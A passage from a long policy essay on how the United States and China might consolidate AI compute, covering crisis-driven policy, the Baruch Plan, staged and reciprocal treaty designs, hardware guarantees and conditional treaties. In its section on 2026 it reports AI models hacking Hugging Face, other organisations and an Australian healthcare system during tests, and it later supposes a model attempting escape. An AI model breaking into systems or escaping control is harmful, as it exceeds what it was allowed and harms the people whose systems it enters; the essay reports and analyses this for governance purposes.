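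If Kingdon is right, the MIRI draft could be useful even though no government supports it now. Officials in a crisis have little time to write a treaty and may use one that has already been drafted. However, Kingdon and Birkland studied policymaking in the United States, where one legislature could settle the matter. Consolidation would have to become politically possible in Washington and Beijing at the same time.

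The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect on the US and Soviet governments. They came close to nuclear war, and each knew that the other had been frightened too. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had proposals ready.

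But the governments agreed only on measures that needed no inspectors. Each could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground tests, and Moscow offered two or three. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and continued to conduct them. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet Union built many more in the meantime.

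The hotline resembles the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026. Consolidation is closer to the ban on underground tests. The two leaders could not settle their dispute over a handful of inspections a year for that ban, even after coming within days of nuclear war. Consolidation would need inspectors at data centres continuously.

### The lesson of COVID-19

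Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much*, doubts that a warning shot would make governments act sensibly. He works at MIRI, which published its draft treaty three years later. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. COVID-19 had killed huge numbers of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments could not agree after that to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, he did not expect them to coordinate on AI.

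Soares considers AI a much harder case than gain-of-function research on viruses. Public money pays for much of the virus research, and only a few scientists want to do the riskiest work. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet in 2022 he saw no prospect of a global ban even on gain-of-function research, and he wrote that attempts to improve policy had achieved "approximately nothing". A reader added that Congress had dropped $30 billion of pandemic preparedness funding from one of President Biden's main bills.

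In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and a pause on such funding at home until officials had written new rules. That is more than Soares saw in 2022, so a crisis can change policy after a delay. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, which would be a long delay for AI. A later president could also cancel the order, and it binds no other government.

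Several readers objected that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can be good at one thing and bad at another that looks easier. One listed cases in which the US government had taken strong action:

- **The attacks of 11 September 2001.** The response was fast and large, but it also led towards a war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.
- **The Y2K computer bug.** Governments and companies acted before any harm occurred. They had a fixed deadline, and each could protect itself by repairing its own computers.
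- **The Nunn-Lugar programme.** From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. This is the closest parallel to consolidation because it brought Americans to a former rival's weapons sites. The Soviet Union was collapsing, however, and its successors badly needed the money.

The same reader suggested that governments respond better when harm is sudden, when it threatens decision-makers personally and when a remedy is ready. A cyberattack on Washington might meet the first two conditions. The third requires a remedy that officials find acceptable, and they might not accept inspectors in data centres.

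Another reader defended Soares by saying that AI would require governments to do better than they ever have. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who argued that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because a more powerful AI system, unlike a more powerful bomb, would probably make its owner richer. Nobody knows at what point the system becomes dangerous, either, and better software keeps reducing the hardware it needs. These are good reasons to expect resistance to consolidation even after a crisis, but a government might still accept losses then that it would have refused before.

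### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI systems repeatedly broke into computers. OpenAI announced in July that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system, according to Sanders's remarks to the Senate, reported by Hindustan Times. In November a series of service failures hit the United States.

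| Event | Evidence that AI was involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI attributed it to its own AI | OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September |
| Break-ins by Anthropic, Meta and Google models, disclosed from July to September | The companies' own disclosures | Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November |
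| Breach of Australia's healthcare system, disclosed in September | The prime minister's statement, as Sanders described it | Washington and Beijing agreed in the same month to open a channel for AI incidents |
| Service outages, November | No finding that AI caused them directly, but the director of national intelligence linked one to repairs of flaws found with AI's help | Trump replaced the national cyber director and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi |

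The dates do not prove that each event caused the response beside it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's delay a precaution and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. But the incidents had made safety a more urgent subject. None of the responses in the right-hand column limits compute.

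The break-ins met two of the conditions for an effective warning. AI had clearly carried them out, and governments could still have controlled the chips. But the companies could treat them as faults in their tests. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given its model access to the internet. The public also had to rely on companies to find and report the break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing that its systems had hacked three organisations. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

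It was harder to tell who was responsible when no company came forward. The research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company, according to KTVU.

The November outages disrupted far more people's lives. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on 13 November alone. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect introduced in July and said that AI agents were not involved. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said investigators had found "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the air traffic failure, according to IBTimes UK's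 *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Both findings were preliminary.

AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations hurried to fix the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" after such repairs, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes all the outages to such repairs. That fits poorly with the FAA's account, in which old equipment became unstable under heavy traffic after a contractor installed a new router.

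Real AI attacks were happening at the same time, which made the outages harder to interpret. The FBI warned that hackers had been using an AI platform called ARTEX to automate break-ins since at least August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quoted Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that AI-based attacks were happening "but this ain't that".

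Many people did not believe the official explanations. Even some of Trump's allies accused his administration of lying or hiding the cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. Sanders said the disruptions and break-ins could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in infrastructure, Common Dreams (2026) reported. The outages seem to have alarmed the public more than the break-ins did, although the evidence that AI was responsible was much weaker for the outages. If politicians use the outages to argue for a pause and investigators confirm the ordinary explanations, people may find the next warning easier to dismiss.

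The companies' response went further than the governments' but was still small. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. In 2022, one of Soares's readers had suggested that a warning shot might make leading developers slow down even if government policy did not change, and hoped this could buy a couple of years. Anthropic's delay was about six weeks. Amodei had become more afraid of AI, but he still called a halt to its development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

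Washington's position was similar. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed dialogue with China but said that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is harder to tell how far the incidents changed minds in Beijing, because Chinese leaders have said little about them in public.

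Soares's argument fits the events of 2026 fairly well, but the year was a weak test of it. None of the incidents did nearly as much damage as those in RAND's exercises, so a small response does not show how leaders would react to something worse. Only a few months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and one of Soares's readers noted that campaigners often expect to need six to ten years to pass a significant law. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence then.

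More AI incidents could build pressure for limits, or people could get used to such incidents. RAND researchers warn that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. According to Sanders, Britain's prime minister said the country had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If such attacks become routine, governments may respond as they do to ordinary cybercrime, by spending more on defence and accepting some losses.

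### How a crisis could speed up the race

A crisis that shows how dangerous AI is may also show how powerful it is. A general who learns that AI agents have shut down a country's banks may want to prevent a repeat, but he may also want such agents for himself.

These two reactions can offset each other. In the worked example, winning the race was worth 1 and a kept halt 0.50. Suppose a crisis raises a government's estimate of the risk from racing alone from 5 to 15 per cent. If nothing else changes, the value of racing against a rival that halts falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so a government that trusts its rival will stop. But if the crisis also makes winning seem worth 1.5, racing alone is worth about 0.68 (0.85 × 1.5 − 0.60), and the government will race even if it is sure that its rival would halt. The same happens whenever winning seems worth more than about 1.3, so a rise of about 30 per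 cent in the prize can cancel the effect of a threefold rise in the perceived risk.

Some American reactions in 2026 pointed in this direction. When Kirsten Davies became national cyber director after the outages, she called for more resilient systems but also wrote, "Our opportunity is to dominate the cyber landscape for generations to come." On the same day Trump described his joint guardrails with Xi, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, KJZZ reported. He had other reasons for that position, including a scandal over Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. Still, a government frightened by a technology can talk to its rival while also trying to weaken it.

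The danger would be greatest if leaders blamed a rival state for the crisis. In RAND's cyber exercise, participants did not know at first whether China was behind the attack. If the White House decided that China was responsible, it would probably want more compute for defence and retaliation. China would respond with its own build-up, even if the attack had come from an AI system that neither government controlled.

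### Whether national control would help

After a serious crisis, each government might take control of the AI chips on its own territory. It could license large training runs, require owners to register their chips, or put the biggest data centres under public ownership or military command. Leaders would find this much easier than consolidating chips under foreign inspection, because they would gain power instead of giving it up.

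National control could make an agreement easier to reach. Under the MIRI draft, states would list their largest clusters almost at once, which a government that already had a register could do. That government would also have the legal power to stop a training run, and would no longer have to persuade dozens of private owners before making a promise to its rival. The US government would gain the most from such powers, since the Chinese state already has more control over its companies.

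But national control could also make chips harder to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose more secrets when the government or the military runs a site. If the Pentagon took over a commercial campus and used it for intelligence work, the United States would have new reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out. China might see the takeover as the start of a secret project to build superintelligence and begin its own. Officials who had gained control of the chips might be reluctant to give it up after the emergency.

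The United States took national control of nuclear technology after the Second World War, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of nuclear materials and the plants that made them. The act also stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb and went on to build its own. Civilian control did not make the programme open, though the law did not cause the rivalry with the Soviet Union. American and Soviet inspectors began living beside each other's missile plants only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

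The effect on an AI agreement would depend on how each government took control of AI compute. A civilian agency could keep military work at separate sites and design its register so that foreign inspectors could check it later. A defence ministry would have less interest in doing either. In an emergency, leaders might still choose the defence ministry, because it has the guards, the money and the authority to act quickly.

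Governments could make the better choice more likely by planning before a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. European governments have begun some of this work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a crisis caused by criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model.

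Washington and Beijing could begin by agreeing on what they must report through their new incident channel. If an American model tried to escape, the agreement would commit Washington to telling Beijing promptly and sharing some of the evidence. Without an agreement, Beijing might learn of the attempt from its spies and conclude that the United States was hiding a weapon.

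## Who moves first: staged and reciprocal designs

Two governments can start exchanging warnings on the same day, and neither loses much if the other stops. Giving up control of weapons or chips is harder, because whichever government goes first is exposed until the other follows. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946, when they tried to agree on how to control the atomic bomb.

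### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls it the first formal US proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

His plan was based on a report that a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March. The committee doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from making bombs, so it wanted an international authority to own the raw materials and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

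Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Baruch made the plan tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until controls were in place. The United States could therefore learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process, losing little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this option a "hidden U.S. veto".

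Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

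Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

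In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments understood the abstentions as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. Governments settled for partial measures under the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts.

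Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to keep it for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The order of steps was also an obstacle, because each step favours one side and the two sides may disagree about how much it is worth. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been about equally powerful.

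They also find some encouragement for advocates of consolidation, because proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But they warn against concluding much from the outcome of a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that most researchers treat the plan's failure as a warning. One study it covers concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

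### Where chips differ from bombs

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so every proposal would have required it to give up weapons and the Soviet Union to give up secrets. Today the United States and China both have AI chips, so they could declare, move or switch off chips on the same day, in whatever amounts they agreed.

Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that agreed with him would give up much less by stopping the development of superintelligence than Truman would have by giving up nuclear weapons.

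Other differences make chips harder to control. Companies own most of them, and a lot of money depends on their use. Scher compares AI with the chemicals that states banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025, though a market's sales and a company's value are different measures. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. The destruction caused by atomic bombs was also widely known by 1946, while AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster.

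Wallace's objection also applies to chips. If the two countries exchanged registers, Beijing would reveal more than Washington, because many of the largest American sites are public knowledge, while outsiders can only guess how many smuggled chips China has. Beijing also could not take the information back if Washington then stopped cooperating. An American concession in the same step, such as export licences for a fixed number of chips, would make the exchange more equal.

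### Six stages, and where the cost jumps

Scher and colleagues describe one way to get from present politics to the MIRI draft agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It has six stages. The last two come after the agreement is in force, when the world would work out how to build superintelligence safely and then do so. The steps before that compare with events as follows:

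| Stage | Step | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Leaders' joint declaration on responsible AI | Partly taken: an unwritten understanding that humans control major military decisions |
| One | Promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections | No agreement announced |
| One | Sharing information about AI developments | Begun: a dialogue, with American hopes of exchanging testing methods |
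| One | Limited declarations about chips | None announced |
| Two | Secure channel between senior officials | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Two | Yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems, their hardware and the location of data centres | None announced |
| Two | Advance notice of large training runs | None announced |
| Three | Negotiations on limits, and trials of ways to verify chip use | Not begun, unless Trump's undefined "joint guardrails" turn out to include them |
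| Four | Training ban, register and inspectors in force | Not begun |

The two governments have carried out the easiest parts of Stages One and Two. These stages mostly require a government to share information with the other side. A government that gives notice of a training run, for example, can still go ahead with it. If relations sour, a government can stop sharing, and it will have given up only the information it has already revealed.

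Governments would have to concede much more at Stage Three. To test whether monitoring works, a government would have to let the other side's experts examine working chips, and its negotiators would have to discuss which training to forbid. Stage Four would open military sites to foreigners and stop companies from building larger models. The first two stages would do little to reduce these concessions.

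Governments could therefore spend years taking only the easier steps. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline nine years before they limited their long-range missiles, and AI might advance too quickly for a delay that long. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling threefold each year, nine years would reduce it by a factor of about 20,000. A single H100 could then produce in 14 hours a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and a register of large clusters would not include that chip.

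Scher and colleagues reply that governments can start now with the steps they are willing to take, and take larger ones as they become more willing. They would use the early stages to track chips and develop verification methods, so that later stages could go faster. The campaign group ControlAI makes a similar point in *Cold War to Code War* about the US-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s, which did little to reduce nuclear arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did. This is a good defence of early steps that build something inspectors will need, but not of a dialogue that only exchanges opinions.

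Governments could also move in smaller steps by testing inspections before accepting any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974. An equivalent for AI would be a trial at one commercial data centre in each country. Each government would see what inspectors could learn, and engineers could fix any leaks of sensitive information. However, the trial would not reduce what a country gives up by accepting a ban on larger models.

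### The largest sites first

States could also divide the task by the size of the site. MIRI's notes to an earlier version of its treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sketch a schedule in which states would declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that.

This would help with a shortage of inspectors, since a few teams could cover a large share of the world's chips. It would also test each government's honesty where lying is hardest. A government that left one of the largest sites off its list would soon be caught, when most of its rival's chips were still unmonitored. Because both sides would declare on the same dates, neither would have to go first.

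The main objection to a staged approach, acknowledged in the notes, is that it gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. To take 10,000 chips out of a 50,000-chip site within the 40 days, a government would have to move 1,250 servers of eight chips each, or about 31 a day, which a few lorries could manage. It could also leave the chips in place and use the time for a last training run. In 40 days the whole site could perform about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, some 170 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

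The notes defend a staged approach on the grounds that earlier agreements also began with what governments could verify. The 1963 test-ban treaty, for example, left out underground explosions. That precedent is not very reassuring, because underground testing went on for decades. The faster schedule in the MIRI draft is a better defence. It starts with the largest sites on the first day and reaches those above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100. Officials from both the host government and the international side would go to the major data centres at once to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Owners of smaller clusters would also have to report them to their own government on the first day, so they could not put off a decision while inspectors took until the later dates to find and check the clusters.

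The faster schedule depends on work done before the agreement takes effect. By then, Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents and companies to have started installing the monitoring equipment. A government that planned to cheat could use this preparation period to hide chips. Each side would therefore need a reliable estimate of the other's chip stock before negotiations became serious, which is one reason to start collecting sales records now.

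Even under the faster schedule, a cluster of 900 chips that nobody checked until day 100 could perform nearly 8×10^24 FLOP, about eight times the ceiling. But if the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP or above, the large sites matter far more, so it makes sense to inspect them first.

### Handing over a tenth at a time

Size tiers determine which chips are monitored first, but a government may still hesitate to put most of its computing power under monitoring within days. It could instead do so in instalments, as its rival does the same. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling recommended that two parties who can't trust each other with a whole bargain divide it into small parts, so that they can test each other's good faith at little risk.

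Suppose the United States and China each agree to place their chips under monitoring over ten rounds, a tenth in each round. A round that both complete is worth 1 to each, so the full deal is worth 10 to each. A government that withholds its tenth while its rival delivers gets 1.5 for that round, and the rival loses 1. The rival then discovers the cheating and stops delivering.

If they exchanged everything at once, a cheat would get 15 instead of 10, and its victim would lose 10. Both governments can foresee this, so neither would hand anything over. Ten rounds change the calculation:

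| Round in which a government cheats | Total it gets | Total from completing the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 10 |

A government that cheats early gains an extra 0.5 but loses the benefits of every later round, so it ends up worse off. The other side loses only the security that a tenth of its chips provides. In the last round, though, there are no later rounds to lose, so a government does better by cheating and keeping its final tenth.

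That temptation can also undermine earlier rounds. If both governments expect the tenth round to fail, each expects only 9 from behaving honestly until then. Cheating in the ninth round gives 9.5, so the ninth round fails too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every round before it, so two governments that followed it strictly would never begin.

They can avoid this by ensuring that each government keeps benefiting from cooperation after the last transfer. If the completed halt is worth 1 a year to each government, one that cheats in round ten gains 0.5 but loses 1 in the first year. The yearly benefit could include chip sales, access to AI services or a lower risk of catastrophe. A government that doubts the risk would need the commercial benefits. Each government must also be willing to end the arrangement if it finds that the other has cheated, even though that would restart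 the race.

The example assumes that each side discovers cheating within one round. If discovery takes three rounds, a cheat can keep back three tenths of its chips while its rival goes on delivering. Rounds therefore have to last at least as long as a thorough inspection, but slow rounds give training methods time to improve. Ten quarterly rounds would take two and a half years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after nine rounds the remaining tenth of a side's chips could train a model as capable as the whole stock could have trained at the start, with about 16 per cent of their capacity to spare. Giving up chips in instalments would offset these improvements only if the two governments restricted research into training methods from the beginning, or moved much faster.

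A more serious weakness is that the example assumes a government that keeps back a tenth of its chips gains about a tenth of what it could gain by keeping them all. If a tenth is enough to build superintelligence, the government gains the full amount. A tenth of China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. A tenth of the 14.4 million in the United States could perform 10^28 in about 80 days, within a single quarterly round. If winning the race were worth 20 on the example's scale, a government with enough hidden chips would cheat whatever the later rounds offered.

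For most of the process, neither side would need to hide any chips, since each would still openly hold many outside monitoring, including half its chips after five rounds. Instalments can protect a government from giving up control of all its chips while its rival gives up none, but they do not prevent a dangerous training run until the deal is almost complete.

A better version would divide the concessions by how intrusive they are and apply each one to all large sites. Both sides might first count the chips, then install cameras, then slow the connections between groups of chips, and only later move small clusters. Each round would still limit what a government could lose, and slowing the connections would restrict large-scale training everywhere. But governments would no longer have the reassurance that most of their chips were untouched.

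### Letting the rival build the lock

Every instalment needs equipment that keeps chips under control after their owner has handed them over, and neither government would trust equipment that the other had designed for its own chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that each side could build the secure casings for the other's monitored chips, with American engineers designing those used in China and Chinese engineers designing those used in the United States. Each side would then want to make casings that the other could not open.

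They also describe a design with duplicate parts. Every AI chip would sit behind two security processors that follow the same specification, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A government would not have to trust its rival's processor, but both sides would still have to trust the casing around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's casing inside the other's. The extra equipment might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, which they hope would be tolerable.

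The obvious objection to reciprocal hardware is that whoever builds it can leave a way in. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they think a hidden weakness in a physical casing might be harder to spot than one in a cipher. They would keep the builder away from the finished chips so that it could not use a hidden flaw. They advise against letting the rival build the processor that enforces the rules, since a flaw there could give the rival control over what the chips do. Governments would also have to develop and test all this first, so reciprocal hardware suits the later rounds of a deal better than the opening one.

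### Small moves that invite a reply

All these designs need a negotiated agreement before anyone acts. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without one, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind, without making the step conditional on a reply. If the rival responds, the government takes a larger step. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself if the rival takes advantage.

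Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The test-ban treaty followed in August, though the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed too. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

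Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a gesture reassures a rival only if it is a costly signal, meaning one that a state planning to exploit the rival would be unwilling to send. A friendly speech fails to reassure because such a state could make one too.

The earlier model of the race, in which winning the whole race is worth 1, shows how large such a signal might have to be. An alarmed government gains 0.90 if a mutual race becomes a mutual halt, so it would sacrifice up to that much to persuade its rival to stop. A calm government that intends to keep racing gains only 0.70 if its rival halts, so it would sacrifice no more than that to deceive the rival into stopping. A gesture that requires a sacrifice between 0.70 and 0.90 therefore tells the two apart, while a calm government would also be willing to make a smaller one. The sacrifice would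 have to be very large, at least 70% of the value of winning the race.

Osgood's small steps make sense because each is meant to win only a small reply. If a gesture is meant to win a tenth of a halt, and the stakes shrink in proportion, a sacrifice of between 0.07 and 0.09 is enough to be convincing. A patient cheat could still make several honest small moves to win a large concession later, so a government should not treat a series of small steps as proof of good intentions.

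The most useful gestures harm a cheating state more than an honest one. A government with nothing to hide might find it mildly embarrassing to invite foreign inspectors to a data centre, while a government with a secret project there would have to move or abandon it. Suppose the visit means a loss of 0.36 for an honest government and 0.72 for a dishonest one. Other states could then tell the two apart, and the honest government would lose half as much as it would from an ordinary gesture, which harms both equally.

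Scher and colleagues list several measures that governments could take today, though they don't present them as part of GRIT. Countries could share the locations of large data centres and refrain from building covert ones. Beijing would learn little about American intentions if Washington shared the location of a site already in the news, because Washington would give up almost nothing by doing so. A promise not to build covert sites is worthless on its own because nobody can verify it. An American invitation to visit a large new campus, or a Chinese declaration of smuggled chips, would be stronger evidence of each country's intentions.

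The strongest objection to GRIT is that a rival may accept the concession and give nothing back. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks Truman lost bargaining power by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before winning anything in return. A president who opened an American site without a Chinese reply would also face accusations of weakness at home. Osgood's answer was to choose steps that leave the country secure even if the rival ignores them. That limits GRIT to starting a negotiation, because neither government could safely put most of its chips under foreign inspection as a gesture.

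### Agreements that wait for a danger sign

A government may also refuse to act because it doubts that anyone is near a dangerous system. It might still agree now to stop later if a specified danger appeared. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how a company or regulator could name a tripwire capability, such as the ability to give many people the expertise to make weapons of mass destruction, and commit to further safeguards if a model acquires it.

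The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, extends the idea to states in its Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It argues that another breakthrough like the transformer could lead to AGI after only a few months of training, so governments need the rules in place beforehand. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, set out how the treaty would work:

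1. Developers of models above a set amount of training compute submit to audits while training is under way. The rules would ideally cover military projects as well as civilian ones.
2. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, examine the models' inner workings as well as their answers.
3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, including loss of control, the member states must make sure that development of the model stops.

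The treaty would have to include the United States and China. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could visit sites. States would remain responsible for enforcing a pause.

Under this design, disagreement about risk gives governments a reason to sign. In the earlier model, a calm government loses 0.25 if it keeps a halt when it could race alone. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance that the danger sign will appear, it expects to lose just 0.025 by promising to halt when it does. An alarmed government that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to get most of the halt it wanted. Each side therefore thinks it has made a good bargain. If the sign then appears and the calm government concludes that the risk is high, it will want to stop too, so it will have less reason to break its promise.

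This approach depends on finding a sign that would convince a state. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are still immature, and that rewording a question can change the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may, for example, answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

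Scher compares waiting for such a sign to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. If a dangerous model already exists when the sign appears, a ban on further training would come too late, and governments would have to control every chip that could run the model. Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures than those in their draft.

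Supporters of a trigger treaty could answer by choosing an earlier warning sign as the trigger, or by putting the burden of proof on developers. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, want companies to give positive evidence that a model is safe before they continue. Development would then stop by default when the evidence was unclear. But the UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict version of this rule might halt frontier development almost as soon as it took effect, and a sceptical government would notice that the promise was no longer easy to make.

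Deciding who should judge whether a model is too dangerous is just as difficult. Institutes may be able to examine secret details only of models developed in their own country. An American institute would then judge American models, and the US government would have to act on its finding just when American companies seemed furthest ahead. China would have to trust that the institute had reported honestly. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could reduce suspicion by conducting inspections, but it would need access that governments are reluctant to give.

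A trigger treaty postpones limits on training until a danger sign appears, but inspections must begin earlier so that auditors can detect the sign in time. A government that doubts the danger may object less to a possible halt than to permanent inspections, especially if they extend to its armed forces.

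## The case that only a catastrophe would bring consolidation about

A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence will resist permanent inspections, however carefully diplomats plan the steps leading to them. Many sceptics conclude that only a catastrophe would bring about consolidation. They argue that great powers do not give up a decisive technology unless defeat or disaster forces them to, and that nothing so far has persuaded leaders that AI is dangerous enough to justify giving it up. They add that a disaster that did persuade leaders might come too late, so people who worry about AI should work on something other than consolidation.

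Few people accept every part of this argument. MIRI's researchers agree that leaders have not been persuaded and that a disaster could come too late, but they conclude that governments need a plan now.

### Technologies that states gave up

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers keep trying to gain strength and seldom surrender any, because no higher authority protects states from one another. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

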